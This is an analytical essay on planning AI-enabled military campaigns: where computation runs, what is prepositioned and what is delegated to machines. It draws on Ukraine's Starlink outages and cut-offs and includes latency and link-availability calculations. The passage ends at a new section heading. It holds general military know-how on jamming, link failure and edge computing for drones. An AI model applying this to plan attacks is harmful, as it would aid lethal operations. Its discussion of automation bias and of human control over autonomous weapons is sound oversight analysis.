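# Operational art for AI-enabled warfare: where computation runs, what is prepositioned and what is delegated to machines

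## Operational art and the three planning questions

Operational art is the planning skill that connects tactical actions, such as battles, air strikes and supply runs, to a state's strategic aims. Commanders and their staffs practise it when they design a campaign, arranging forces in time and space so that many separate actions serve one purpose. Armed forces now use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort imagery, suggest targets, steer drones and draft plans. These uses need compute, meaning processing hardware and the power, cooling and connections that keep it running, and an enemy can attack every part of it. Campaign planners must therefore consider where to place computers, as well as fuel, ammunition and roads.

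*Operational Art Unbound*, by Kamena, credits the Soviet theorist Aleksandr Svechin with coining the term "operational art" in the 1920s. By then armies numbered in the millions and fronts ran for hundreds of miles, so no single battle could make an enemy quit, and a series of operations had to be arranged to do it. The US Army adopted the idea in its field manuals of 1982 and 1986. Kamena quotes the definition in current US joint doctrine, the guidance common to all the services, which dates from July 2025. It defines operational art as a "cognitive approach by commanders and staffs", based on their skill, experience and judgement, for developing campaigns and operations, and says it helps the force to "link tactical employment of forces to strategic objectives". The older wording, in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 5-0 Executive Summary*, gives more detail on method. The planner integrates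 ends (the objectives), ways (how to use the forces) and means (the forces themselves), and evaluates the risks.

Suppose a commander has two divisions advancing on separate roads and only enough fuel to keep one of them moving this week. Giving all the fuel to the northern division may win a river crossing, but it could also strand the southern division where the enemy can attack it. Holding both back until more fuel arrives keeps the force intact but gives the enemy a week to dig in. *Operational Art In The Digital Age* (Hochfellner, 2026) describes this dilemma in general terms, noting that reinforcing one line of effort may exhaust another too early, while delay preserves strength but loses tempo. The right choice depends on what the crossing is for, so knowing how to cross a river is not enough to decide.

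Kamena also warns against stretching the term. If everything a military does counts as operational art, the term no longer distinguishes anything, and officers who design years of peacetime activity start making political choices that belong to civilians. He accepts new subject matter as long as it concerns arranging actions toward a campaign aim. Deciding whether a brigade's targeting software can run without a satellite link meets that condition, but choosing a ministry's payroll server does not.

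### Computation as a campaign choice

Supply technology has reshaped campaigns before. *Artificial Intelligence and Operational Art* (Pritchard, 2019), a student monograph from the US Army Command and General Staff College, gives the example of railways in the American Civil War. They contributed to Ulysses Grant's victories in the Vicksburg campaign, but they also produced "railhead" armies, which could not move far from the end of the line. A force that depends on a distant data centre is similarly constrained by its radio or satellite link.

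*The coming compute war in Ukraine* (Kaluderovic, 2026) opens with an imagined attack near Kharkiv. A Ukrainian commander launches eight hundred drones that rely on Western data centres to match sensors with weapons. Eighteen minutes in, Russian electronic warfare units cut the ground uplinks, and the drones follow their preloaded instructions. Ukrainian sensors detect the Russian artillery moving, but the new positions cannot reach the drones, which keep attacking places the guns have left.

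Clara Kaluderovic, a fellow of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, concludes from this that commanders have to understand what computation must happen when and where, what they can preposition (put in place before the links fail), and which decisions they can delegate to autonomous systems. They also have to decide what must stay under human control even when that makes execution slower. This is part of the delegation question, since any decision withheld from the machine falls to a person, so the three planning questions are location, prepositioning and delegation.

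The answer to one planning question changes the answers to the others. In the Kharkiv scenario, a server travelling with the brigade could have sent the drones the guns' new positions without a satellite. Alternative orders loaded before launch could have listed the places where the guns were likely to move. Drones permitted to search for the guns on their own would have needed neither. But the server costs money and becomes a target, orders written in advance go out of date, and a drone that is free to search may find the wrong thing. Kaluderovic uses the scenario as a warning to argue for investment in computing, and she reports no trial comparing forces with and without such servers.

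### Four layers

Her answer on location is a structure of four layers.

| Layer | Where it sits | Main work | Connection it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign cloud | Large data centres, mostly in allied countries | Gathering data on a large scale, training AI models, finding patterns across a whole theatre of war | Reliable links of high capacity |
| Domestic data centres | Hardened sites inside the country at war | Theatre coordination, merging regional sensor data, command software, logistics planning | National networks, with no need of links abroad |
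| Forward nodes | Rugged servers with brigades and battalions | Tactical coordination, passing targets from sensors to weapons, managing hundreds of drones | Local links; higher networks may be weak or gone |
| Onboard computing | Processors inside drones, vehicles and sensors | Avoiding obstacles, recognising targets, keeping formation | None |

Kaluderovic states the assumption explicitly for the top and bottom layers; the entries for the two middle layers are inferred from the tasks she assigns them. She expects most combat to take place somewhere between full connection and none, so her design relies heavily on the middle layers. Engineers use "the edge" to mean both forward nodes and onboard computing, as opposed to central computing in large data centres far from the fighting. Limited transmission capacity is part of the case for the edge, since one high-definition drone video can take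 up most of what a satellite terminal can send.

*Operationalizing Artificial Intelligence and the Edge Continuum for Joint All-Domain Dominance* (Cartwright and Kandasamy, 2023) divides the layers by military echelon instead. James Cartwright is a former vice chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Jags Kandasamy heads the company Latent AI. Their lowest layer consists of sensors and the platforms that carry them, the next merges the sensors' data, a command layer serves human decision-makers, and a strategic layer holds the fixed data centres. They assume that networks are constrained or denied in every layer except the strategic one. Their rule is to do the work as close to the sensor as possible and pass only the harder problems upward.

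Kaluderovic adds a distinction between data centres at home and abroad. One abroad is safer from missiles, but its users give up some sovereign control and depend on a longer path that the enemy can attack. Neither scheme includes measurements of how much a force loses as it falls back from one layer to the next, which a planner would want before deciding how much to spend on each layer.

Both schemes place training in the top layer. Training means fitting a model to examples, such as thousands of drone images in which people have marked the tanks. It takes a great deal of data and hardware, but it doesn't have to happen during an attack. Inference means running the trained model on a new image to get an answer, and a small processor inside a drone can often do this.

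A forward node with a trained model on its disk can therefore go on recognising tanks after the link to the data centre fails, but the model stops improving. The unit cannot send back pictures of a new decoy for the next round of training, or receive a corrected model. Kaluderovic writes that a technique which works for Ukrainian drone units on a Monday may meet a Russian counter by Friday and need another change by the following Monday. At that pace, an hour without a link makes little difference to the model, while a fortnight could leave the unit with one that the enemy has learned to fool. For the prepositioning question, planners therefore need to know how up to date the stored models and data are, as well as whether they are there.

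### How links fail

A link can fail in several ways, and a remedy for one may not work for another. Jamming drowns a radio signal in noise. Kaluderovic notes that Starlink, SpaceX's network of low-orbit satellites, is hard to jam in orbit, but its ground terminals are much easier to disrupt. A cyberattack can disable the network without damaging any antennas. A missile can destroy a relay or a data centre. The supplier can change its policy and withdraw the service. Users can also overload the connection by sending more video feeds than it can carry.

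Some attacks corrupt messages without cutting the link. In *Empowered edge versus the centralization trap*, a February 2024 Breaking Defense article, the China specialist Dean Cheng asks how far troops would trust their communications if an enemy were altering every third message. Spare routes do not help much against such an attack, because the problem is the content of the messages.

Fibre-optic cable resists jamming but will not help if the data centre at the far end has lost power. A second satellite company protects against a change of policy by the first, though the same jammer may reach both sets of terminals. Alexander Kott, a former chief scientist of the US Army Research Laboratory, suggested to Breaking Defense that AI could route messages around a failed relay and hold back surveillance video so that target coordinates get through. Local computing is the most general remedy because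 it helps whatever the cause of the break. But Kaluderovic concedes that a machine working alone gives up much of the coordination and learning that central processing allows. For example, a drone may recognise a tank but have no information that another drone is already attacking it.

### Mission command and central direction

Armies had to deal with broken communications links long before they had computers. Their best-known answer was mission command, in which a commander states the intent and the limits and leaves the execution to human subordinates. Under central direction, by contrast, a headquarters makes the decisions in detail and subordinates carry them out. The US Army's *Mission Command* (2019) defines mission command as an approach that "empowers subordinate decision making and decentralized execution appropriate to the situation".

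The manual traces the practice to Prussian reforms after Napoleon's victory at Jena. The reformers had realised that a commander in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff. The superior was to supply a clear goal, the resources and a time frame, leaving the subordinate to act within the superior's intent, even against earlier instructions if the situation had changed. American regulations of 1905 tied this to communications, stating that "detailed instructions are to be avoided" where orders took a long time to arrive and conditions might change on the way.

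Mission command also has to be prepared before radios fail. The US Army lists competence, mutual trust and shared understanding among the conditions for it, and officers build those through years of common training.

Computing complicates the old bargain because it can carry far more information to the top. Matei and Reed (2025), in *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, want detailed data to flow up and short statements of intent to flow down, with AI condensing the material at each step. They acknowledge that this flow can tempt senior commanders to supervise every tactical decision. The Mitchell Institute's *Distributed Judgment* (2026) usefully distinguishes sharing information from holding the authority to decide. Under that distinction, access to a company's drone video does not give a general a reason to direct the company. The paper finds a model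 for this in US Marine Corps doctrine, which has units share information closely while authority moves down to subordinate leaders, and which treats degraded communications as a normal condition of war.

Missiles and cyberattacks launched from thousands of miles apart can converge on one target only if someone coordinates them, and Kott thinks this has to happen at a higher level of command. Sidharth Kaushal of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, told Breaking Defense that there is "a perfectly coherent argument" for an all-powerful theatre commander, who can be very lethal when everything goes right. But such a commander needs hundreds or thousands of working connections to scattered units, and the enemy can attack those connections even when the headquarters is deep underground. Kott expects forces always to use a mix of central and decentralised control,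 so planners have to decide which tasks can continue if central direction is lost.

### Chinese and American leanings

One argument is that China and the United States will use AI for command in opposite ways. On this view, China's leaders will use it to direct the war from a headquarters with a view of the whole battlefield, because they do not trust junior officers, while American forces will give it to junior leaders who are used to mission command.

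This view has some support. Kevin Pollpeter of CNA, an American research organisation, pointed out to Breaking Defense that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) is the armed wing of the Communist Party and that Xi Jinping has, if anything, strengthened the role of its political commissars. Kaushal cited the "Five Incapables", the PLA's own list of failings, which includes that lower-ranking officers cannot operate under uncertainty.

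But Pollpeter also finds that Chinese writing on networked warfare is "very much geared towards pushing authority down to the lowest levels", though he considers it an open question whether practice will follow. Nathan Beauchamp-Mustafaga of the research organisation RAND knows of PLA writings on how AI could help frontline commanders make decisions, but he cannot tell how much they influence the leadership and thinks it is too early to judge. Cheng rejects the premise that authoritarian armies cannot innovate, citing Nazi Germany as a counterexample.

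The American half of the argument is also open to question. Kaushal describes Western command systems as hub-and-spoke, with processing concentrated in a few large air operations centres. In a paper on mission command, the Joint Chiefs of Staff identified an inclination to centralise decisions to reduce risk or for supposed efficiency. General Stephen Townsend, quoted in the US Army's *TRADOC CG emphasizes the importance of mission command*, admitted that many soldiers found mission command "confusing or insincere". In a 2025 thesis summarised in Air University's *JADO Command Philosophy, Distributed Headquarters, and Mission-Type Orders*, Major Salvatore Corrado argues that Air Force doctrine still restricts the delegation of authority because it took shape in counterterrorism campaigns against enemies who could not contest American operations.

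The evidence supports a difference in professed attitudes. The PLA openly doubts its junior officers, while American doctrine calls for senior officers to trust theirs. There is much less evidence of how either force would behave with its communications links down. The evidence on China comes from military writings and outsiders' readings of them, mostly from 2024 or before, and China has not fought a large war since 1979. Pritchard even saw the two countries' experiments with autonomous operations converging.

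### Location, authority and intervention

Pritchard's student monograph, which has no official standing, was an early attempt to bring AI into operational art. He proposed a new element, "grip", with two scales. The first is autonomy. At its lower end, a human sets the machine's parameters and must issue new rules whenever the environment changes (human in the loop). Further up, the AI adjusts the parameters itself under human oversight (human on the loop). The second, role-exchange, describes how much of the staff's planning and operating work the AI takes over. A commander would tighten or loosen grip on both scales as circumstances changed, accepting more risk for more tempo when loosening it. Pritchard compared this to how commanders already centralise and decentralise authority over people.

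The comparison with mission command is helpful up to a point. Mission command relies on a subordinate who notices that an order no longer fits and departs from it to serve the commander's intent. Pritchard expects competing AI systems to produce solutions that baffle their commanders, which is a less reassuring kind of initiative. Neither of his scales covers where the AI runs or whether anyone can reach it.

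Those omissions matter because discussions of military AI can easily confuse three decisions: where a calculation runs, who has authority to act on the result, and whether a human can still intervene. Changing where the calculation runs does not by itself change who has authority. In the lowest layer of Cartwright and Kandasamy's design, a sensor's output can go straight to a weapon or to a person who decides whether to fire. A drone that recognises a tank with its own processor may still have to wait for its crew's approval. A staffed data centre could also send out firing orders that nobody there has read.

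Authority can also shift to machines without anyone deciding to delegate it. Matei and Reed cite Robert Sparrow and Adam Henschke on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Sparrow and Henschke warn that a human team that always follows a reliable AI has in effect put the AI in command, even if the organisation chart shows a human in charge.

To intervene, the person needs a working link, enough information to see that something is wrong, and time to act before the weapon does. US policy comes close to this when it defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. In Kaluderovic's scenario, the Ukrainian commander has full authority over the eight hundred drones throughout but cannot use it after the eighteenth minute. The drones fly on because someone chose that behaviour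 before launch. They could instead have been set to turn back or land when the signal disappeared, but then the enemy could have stopped the attack by switching on a jammer.

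## Ukraine: foreign cloud, satellite links and processing near the front

Ukraine made its first large decision about where to keep its computing a week before Russia's invasion of February 2022, when parliament allowed ministries and companies to move their data to cloud data centres abroad. The law had previously required certain government data and some private data to stay on servers inside the country. Without the change, officials would have had to break the law or leave the data within reach of Russian missiles.

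Amazon's *Safeguarding Ukraine's data to preserve its present and build its future* describes the move from the supplier's side. On the day of the invasion, Amazon's cloud staff met Ukrainian officials to discuss bringing in Snowballs, rugged devices that store data and transfer it to the cloud. The first set reached Kraków, Poland, two days later and arrived in Ukraine that night. By the fourth month of the war, Amazon had moved more than ten petabytes (ten million gigabytes) from 42 government authorities, 24 universities, a large remote-learning school and dozens of companies. PrivatBank, which serves about 40 per cent of the population, moved 270 applications and four petabytes of client data in under 45 days. It is unclear whether the ten-petabyte total includes these four.

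These figures come from Amazon, which had an interest in presenting its work favorably. Still, the benefit is clear, because a land record that is also stored in another country survives a missile strike on a server room in Kyiv.

Most of this data also isn't needed immediately. A landowner who can't open the registry can try again the next day, but if a target's position reaches an artillery crew an hour late, the target has probably moved.

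### Delta and the satellite link

Ukraine's battlefield software moved abroad after the registries. Delta is a shared digital map of the war, which volunteers began building in 2016 and the Ministry of Defence took over in 2023. In February of that year, the cabinet approved its use by the defence forces and allowed the ministry to host it outside Ukraine. The ministry's reason was to protect Delta from missiles and cyberattacks, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Govt of Ukraine decides to introduce Delta system in Defense Forces*.

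*Does Ukraine Already Have Functional CJADC2 Technology?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, reports that troops enter more than 600,000 enemy objects into Delta each month. Drone crews use Delta to schedule about 106,000 missions a month, so that they do not jam one another or compete for the same frequencies. An AI program called Avengers was detecting about 12,000 pieces of enemy equipment a week in video from drones and ground cameras. Delta stores and processes all its data on servers abroad. According to CSIS, this causes difficulty where internet access is poor, but Starlink has eased the problem at the front.

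A platoon may be studying a trench three kilometres away on a map whose data is stored in another country. Units also use Starlink to talk to one another and to fly some of their drones. Ukraine has received more than 50,000 terminals over four years, according to The Kyiv Independent's *'Don't believe in fairy tales'*. A server travelling with the brigade could hold a copy of the map, but sending a message to the next battalion would still require a radio or a cable.

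### The outage of July 2025

Starlink failed around the world on the evening of 24 July 2025, though it had not been attacked. *Ukraine says Starlink's global outage hit its military communications* (Hunder, 2025) quotes Robert Brovdi, the commander of Ukraine's drone forces, who wrote at 10.41 pm that the service was down "across the entire front". It returned between about 12.35 and 1.05 am, after some 150 minutes, according to *Starlink back online overnight* (Ukrainska Pravda, 2025). *Global Starlink failure cuts off Ukraine's battlefield comms* (NV, 2025) quotes a SpaceX vice president who blamed internal software that runs the core of the network.

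Brovdi reported that crews kept flying combat missions without live video feeds and used strike drones for reconnaissance. A drone on a direct radio link could presumably still send video to its own crew, while headquarters farther back lost the feed. Another drone commander said his unit had postponed several missions, Polskie Radio reported.

Oleksandr Dmitriev is the founder of OCHI, a system that gathers the feeds of thousands of Ukrainian drone crews. He told Hunder that without an internet connection "the ability to conduct combat operations is practically gone", and he called for local communication systems that do not need the internet. Brovdi's account of the same night is less drastic, since his crews kept fighting.

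The outage was a mild test. It ended before supplies, orders or stored maps went badly out of date. It probably hindered both armies, since Ukrainian officials said that Russian troops were using Starlink widely. The Russians also had no warning that would have let them prepare an attack.

### Russia loses Starlink

SpaceX has never officially sold Starlink in Russia, but Russian units obtained terminals through third countries and registered them to front men. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) dates reports of this to 2024. The units first used the terminals for internet access and to relay drone video. By the end of 2025 they were fixing terminals to attack drones, which let operators steer the drones by live video far behind Ukrainian lines. The Insider's *No connection* (2026) reports that one such drone apparently struck a passenger train in the Kharkiv region on 27 January 2026, killing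 six people.

Ukraine and SpaceX responded within days. By 31 January terminals lost their signal above 90 kilometres an hour, which ruled out most uses on fast drones. On 2 February Ukraine's defence minister announced that only approved terminals on a whitelist would work. Soldiers registered theirs through Delta, and on 5 February SpaceX cut off all terminals that were not on the list.

*Russians cut off from the Starlink system. Day 1448 of the war* (2026), from the Polish state-funded research centre OSW, reports that the first phase of disruption lasted several days, during which Russian units relied mainly on traditional communications and, by some accounts, were less active. On 9 February Serhiy Beskrestnov, an adviser to the Ukrainian defence minister, said that Russia had begun mass deliveries of terminals for its own Yamal and Express satellites. Russian drone units were also making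 more use of mesh networks, in which each radio relays traffic for the others.

Russia's substitutes for Starlink were worse. The new dishes have to point in a fixed direction, which makes them easier to find and hit, according to a Ukrainian expert in RFE/RL's *Russia's Starlink Setback*. The volume of data that drones produce overloads mesh radios. A Ukrainian deputy battalion commander told The Kyiv Independent that Russian drone pilots now had to pass information by radio, where he could intercept it. A force that falls back on an older link can therefore lose secrecy as well as speed.

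Estimates of the damage differ widely. UNN's *Starlink terminals on the "whitelist" are working* quotes Beskrestnov's claim at the time that "all troop control has collapsed" on the Russian side, but he is a party to the war and RFE/RL could not immediately verify such claims. According to OSW's report for the week ending 10 February, Ukrainian troops were attacking in Zaporizhzhia while Russian troops gained ground near Sloviansk, captured the town of Shakhove and advanced inside Kostiantynivka. The Russian army could hardly have made these gains if its command had collapsed, although some of these operations had probably begun before the cut-off.

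The effect was still visible a month later. The Moscow Times' *1 Month In, How Has Starlink Shutdown Impacted Russia's War Effort?* (2026) cites a finding by the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, that Ukraine took more territory than it lost in the last two weeks of February, its first such gain since 2023. Ukrainian media put the recaptured area at up to 300 square kilometres, while the mapping project DeepState marked it as a grey zone that neither side fully held. The Ukrainian analyst Ivan Stupak described Russian infantry who could not tell what was happening to their left or right. He counted the loss of Starlink as one of several factors and said the Ukrainian gains were neither a breakthrough nor a strategic turning point.

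### The speed caps on Ukraine

The February speed limit had spared Ukrainian drones because their terminals could use Starshield, SpaceX's military service, which runs over the same satellites. On the night of 14 October 2026, Starshield terminals began losing their connection above about 160 kilometres an hour. The Straits Times' *Ukraine says SpaceX limits Starlink operations, disrupting military* (2026) quotes Beskrestnov, by then a presidential adviser, as saying that Ukraine had received no warning. The 7th Rapid Reaction Corps, in the south-east, saw dropouts of 10 to 20 seconds at 110 to 120 kilometres an hour and cancelled some missions. According to Meduza's *How Ukraine's military uses Starlink* (2026), the threshold fell to between 60 and 80 kilometres an hour the next day and rose again a day later. Ukraine's Defence Ministry announced on 24 October that connections were stable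 at over 400 kilometres an hour.

The cap did the most harm to drones that have to fly fast. Interceptors could not stay connected while flying fast enough to catch Russia's jet-powered attack drones. The cap also disrupted supply deliveries by large drones and strikes on Russian supply lines in occupied territory. Ukraine's attacks on oil refineries inside Russia did not depend on Starlink, which does not work there. A stationary dish at a command post probably kept its connection.

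Nobody has established who ordered the limits on Starshield for Ukraine. Two American officials and a Western one traced the order to the White House, according to The Straits Times' *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House*. The Wall Street Journal reported that Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX, gave the order himself, according to The Indian Express' *How Starlink, Starshield pause exposed Ukraine's drone warfare vulnerability* (2026). Musk said that only the US military or the president could limit Starshield, and President Trump denied responsibility. At the time, the US was pressing Ukraine to stop striking refineries.

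On 12 November President Zelensky said that a Starshield speed cap of 161 kilometres an hour had returned. Two Ukrainian military sources confirmed this in The Kyiv Independent's *Starshield speed restrictions return, hampering efforts to intercept Russian drones*. SpaceX called the report false in a reply to Ars Technica, according to The Vanguard USA's *Zelensky Says Starshield Limits Are Back; SpaceX Denies It* (2026).

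Although responsibility remains unsettled, Kyiv did not hold the control that protected Ukraine from Russian drones in February and could also ground Ukrainian interceptors in October. A planner can conclude that an agreement with a supplier to block an enemy's terminals does not guarantee that the customer's own will keep working.

### Would command collapse within days?

Kaluderovic argued in March 2026 that Starlink had become a single point of failure. If the link went down, she wrote, "the current architecture of warfighting would collapse within days". She cited the July 2025 outage as evidence. Musk said in October 2026 that without Starlink the Ukrainian front line "would collapse immediately".

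| Episode | Who was affected | What they lost | Duration | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 outage | Ukrainian units along the whole front, and probably Russian users | All Starlink service | About two and a half hours | Missions without live feeds; reconnaissance with strike drones |
| February 2026 cut-off | Russian units with unregistered terminals | All Starlink service | Still in force a month later; substitutes on their way within about four days | Radio and other older means; advances in several sectors |
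| October 2026 speed cap | Ukrainian drones and other fast-moving equipment | Connection above a threshold that varied from about 60 to 160 km/h | Ten days | Slow and stationary users; strikes inside Russia |

The front held on the night of the July outage, which is evidence against Musk's word "immediately", but the outage was too short to test a claim about what would happen over days. The October cap lasted longer but left much of the network running. The Russian case is closest to what Kaluderovic describes, because the Russian army lost the whole service for weeks while Ukraine's army kept it. The Russian army lost ground and coordination but did not collapse.

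Ukraine might still fare worse than Russia did. Its shared map runs on foreign servers, and it has built its drone campaign around satellite control. Starlink has more than 10,000 satellites. OneWeb, the closest European alternative, has roughly 600, and its terminals are clunkier and more expensive. But Ukraine has had warnings that Russia did not. In October its Defence Ministry was deploying backup channels, according to UA.News' *The Ukrainian Ministry of Defense is trying to determine the reason* (2026). In *Ukraine May Have Found Its Starlink Replacement*, Axe (2026) repeats a claim that Ukraine has turned to an Israeli satellite system for its refinery strikes, though a link for a few long-range drones would not replace one that serves a whole front.

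Kaluderovic also claims, more narrowly, that Ukraine had no alternative able to sustain its current tempo of command. The evidence supports this claim well, since crews postponed or cancelled missions in both July 2025 and October 2026. Collapse within days is possible but unproven, so a campaign plan should allow for a long period of slower, less coordinated fighting as well as sudden defeat.

### Electricity and computing at home

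Hosting the servers in Ukraine would shorten the network path to them, but they would need a reliable electricity supply. Kaluderovic writes that Russian strikes have destroyed about nine gigawatts of generating capacity, roughly half of the pre-war level, with blackouts lasting up to four days. In her account, attacks on power stations leave less electricity for domestic computing and so push Ukraine towards foreign data centres, whose links Russia can also attack.

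Kaluderovic's remedy includes bunker-grade data centres in western Ukraine, which is far from the front but still within range of Russian strikes. On 7 February 2026, two days after SpaceX cut off the Russian terminals, a Russian air attack mainly hit the west. OSW reports serious damage to the Dobrotvir and Burshtyn thermal power plants and to a large substation in Lviv Oblast that carried electricity imported from Hungary. Reactors at two nuclear plants reduced their output, and most regions had emergency power cuts. Ukraine claimed to have destroyed 382 of the 408 drones, but only 24 of the 37 cruise missiles. A bunker would protect the processors from such an attack, but they would still need electricity. Kaluderovic therefore also asks for dedicated power supplies, such as protected generators, solar arrays with batteries and small nuclear reactors. The reactors are at best a long-term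 answer, and generators need regular fuel deliveries.

Russia, by contrast, has favoured computing under its own control. Kaluderovic says that Moscow accepts lower performance in return for independence, and counts about 251 Russian data centres against 58 in Ukraine. The count does not measure how much each centre can process. Russian military planners reach their data centres largely over domestic fibre-optic cable, which a jammer cannot block, but the buildings can still be attacked (see the next section). Russia also depends on China for about 80 per cent of the critical technologies in its drones.

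The February cut-off shows a gap in this independence. Russia could keep its data at home and still lose the connection between a trench and a drone, because its troops had come to rely on smuggled terminals for an American network. Russia's answer is Rassvet, its own low-orbit satellite network. By February, Russia had built 16 satellites and planned to launch them later in the year. By October, according to Kirichenko (2026) in *As Starlink Falters for Ukraine, Russia's Rival Rassvet Network Is Already Flying*, the network was already guiding Russian drones over the front, though analysts described it as small, slow to launch and partly broken.

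### When sending the data away is faster

Whether a task should go to a distant data centre depends partly on time, which a planner can estimate with a short formula:

Remote time = data ÷ uplink rate + round-trip delay + remote processing time

Local time = local processing time

Kaluderovic says one Starlink terminal can send data at 10 to 30 megabits per second (Mbps), its uplink rate, with a delay of 25 to 60 milliseconds.

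Suppose a drone crew wants a computer to look for tanks in a photograph of two megabytes, which is 16 megabits. At 20 Mbps the upload takes 0.8 seconds. Adding a delay of 0.06 seconds and a remote processing time of 0.05 gives a total of 0.91 seconds. If a small model on the crew's own server needs 0.3 seconds, local processing is faster. If the picture calls for a large model that would take the local server five seconds, it is quicker to send it away. But if other users crowd the link and leave only 2 Mbps, the upload alone takes eight seconds and the local server wins again. (The processing times here are invented for illustration.)

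A text message of a thousand characters uploads in less than a thousandth of a second, so nearly all the time taken to get a reply from a remote model is network delay and processing. Headquarters can therefore send short reports to a distant model over a link that would be useless for pictures.

Video is the hardest case because the feed is continuous. One high-definition feed at 25 frames a second needs about 10 Mbps, a figure Kaluderovic takes from a 2018 Carnegie Mellon University study of how edge computing could save bandwidth in drone video analysis. A 20 Mbps uplink can carry two such feeds. With a third, the cameras produce 30 megabits every second and the terminal sends 20. After one minute, 600 megabits are waiting, and a new frame waits 30 seconds to be sent. In practice the software would drop frames or blur the picture to keep up, but the commander would lose either timeliness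 or detail.

A thousand video feeds need 10,000 Mbps, the full uplink of 500 terminals at 20 Mbps each. Kaluderovic acknowledges that no commander would stream video from every drone. She proposes processing the video locally and sending only the results, such as the type and position of each vehicle. She estimates that this would cut the load to 100 Mbps, which five terminals could carry.

Moving very large amounts of data by road on storage devices can be faster than sending it over a network, which explains the use of Amazon's Snowball devices in 2022. Ten petabytes would take about 127 years to send over a 20 Mbps uplink, and about three months over a dedicated 10 Gbps line.

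Delay matters least of the terms in the formula at these values. A drone flying at 160 kilometres an hour covers less than three metres in 60 milliseconds. In a dropout like those of October 2026, lasting 10 to 20 seconds at 110 to 120 kilometres an hour, it covers about 300 to 670 metres. The formula leaves out such interruptions, which can do far more harm than ordinary delay.

### Allowing for a link that may fail

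To account for interruptions, let p be the probability that the link works when the unit needs it, V_r the value of the result when remote processing works, and V_e the value of the result from local equipment alone. If a failed link leaves the unit with nothing, remote processing alone is worth pV_r on average. It is better than local processing only if p is greater than V_e/V_r.

Suppose a brigade finds 100 enemy vehicles a day using a distant data centre and 70 using its own server. Relying on the data centre alone is better only if the link works more than 70 per cent of the time. The brigade can also use the data centre when the link works and its own server when it doesn't. This yields pV_r + (1 − p)V_e, less the cost of the local hardware, where p is the share of time the link works and V_r and V_e are the values of remote and local processing.

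| Probability that the link works | Remote alone | Local alone | Remote with local fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 99 | 70 | 99.7 |
| 0.70 | 70 | 70 | 91 |
| 0.40 | 40 | 70 | 82 |

These figures are vehicles found per day, before subtracting the cost of the server. The fallback adds 42 vehicles a day when the link works only 40 per cent of the time, but less than one when the link is nearly perfect, in which case it may not be worth buying.

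The value chosen for p therefore determines the answer, and a yearly average is the wrong value to use. A network whose only failure in a year was an outage of two and a half hours would have been available 99.97 per cent of the time. But an enemy chooses when to jam. If a link works on 360 days and fails on the five days of the enemy's offensive, its average availability is 98.6 per cent, but p is zero during the offensive. Friendly users also send the most traffic during an attack, so overload is most likely then.

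The right value of p also differs between tasks. During the October cap, p was close to one for a parked terminal and close to zero for an interceptor that had to exceed the speed limit. Past interference would not have predicted the cap or the February cut-off, because both followed from decisions by people outside the force using the link. A planner has to estimate p for a particular task and time, against an enemy who is trying to break the link and with a supplier who may change the terms.

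An average also doesn't show whether failures happen together. If a hundred drones use a hundred independent links, each with a p of 0.9, about ninety will normally stay connected. If they all use one network with the same p, there is a nine in ten chance that every drone stays connected and a one in ten chance that none does. The expected number is ninety in both cases, but the difference would matter a great deal to a commander planning an assault.

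The basic model undervalues remote processing because it sets the result to zero when the link fails. Ukrainian crews still flew missions without video in July 2025. If the brigade in the example could find 30 vehicles a day without the link, using radios and paper maps, remote processing alone would be the better choice above a p of about 0.57 instead of 0.70. The model can also overvalue the local server, because it treats V_e as fixed even though the server's stored data and AI software go out of date during a long break in the link.

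The cost estimates are no firmer. Kaluderovic writes that a forward node for a battalion's autonomous systems might cost two million dollars, or five million with hardening, backup power and cooling. She then compares a three-million-dollar node coordinating 500 drones and vehicles with spending the same sum on more of them, but does not explain the new figure. Spread over 500 machines, the three estimates come to 4,000, 10,000 and 6,000 dollars each. The highest is the most appropriate to compare with other purchases, since a node without power or cooling will not run. A brigade that wants to survive the loss of one node also has to buy two.

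### Memory, power and endurance

A local server or onboard processor must also be able to run the model. CSIS's *Harnessing Edge AI to Strengthen National Security* explains that large general-purpose models run in the cloud because serving millions of users takes enormous resources, but that engineers can compress smaller, specialised models to fit small processors such as NVIDIA's Jetson.

Memory is the first limit on which models can run near the front. A model consists mostly of weights, the numbers adjusted during training, and the processor needs quick access to all of them. A language model with 20 billion weights takes up 40 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight. Storing each weight in four bits reduces this to 10 gigabytes, usually with some loss of accuracy, and the model needs further memory for the text it is working on. A rugged server at a brigade headquarters could hold such a model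 and keep summarising reports after losing its satellite link, but a small drone would struggle to hold it. An image-recognition model with ten million weights needs only ten megabytes at eight bits per weight, so a cheap processor on a drone can recognise a vehicle during flight. Some of the drones described in a later section use this ability to steer themselves to a target.

Power is a tighter limit for anything that runs on a battery. Gerald Mako, in Small Wars Journal's *The Power Trap* (2026), argues that jamming drains drones' batteries by forcing them to process data on board. He writes that in recent American exercises in the Indo-Pacific, drones that had once loitered for hours quickly ran out of power after losing the link, and operators had to choose between abandoning the mission and losing the aircraft. He gives no measurements and does not identify the exercises.

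The size of the effect depends on how much power the machine uses for everything else. On a 100 watt-hour battery, a small helicopter-type drone that draws 200 watts to stay in the air can fly for 30 minutes, and a 15-watt processor shortens that by about two minutes. On the same battery, a winged drone that cruises on 50 watts can fly for two hours, but a 25-watt processor cuts this to an hour and twenty minutes. A ground sensor drawing two watts would run for 50 hours, but for little more than eight with a ten-watt processor switched on all the time. Mako's warning is therefore most serious for machines meant to wait or watch for long periods, though designers can reduce the loss by switching on the processor only when a simple detector picks up movement. Switching off a drone's satellite terminal after it loses the link also offsets some of the processor's power use.

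Local processing can also make a unit harder to find, an advantage that none of these calculations include. Radio transmissions reveal where a unit is, and CSIS cites the Russian headquarters at Chornobaivka, which Ukrainian forces located and struck. A node that sends a few short reports a day is harder to find than one that streams video.

CSIS and Mako both favour a mix of central and local processing. Mako wants onboard AI that can work alone, and low-power satellite links that open briefly so that machines can coordinate and receive new models. Such a force could operate without a constant link, but it would have to decide in advance what to send first when one opened.

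## The 2026 strikes on Gulf data centres and the American forward nodes

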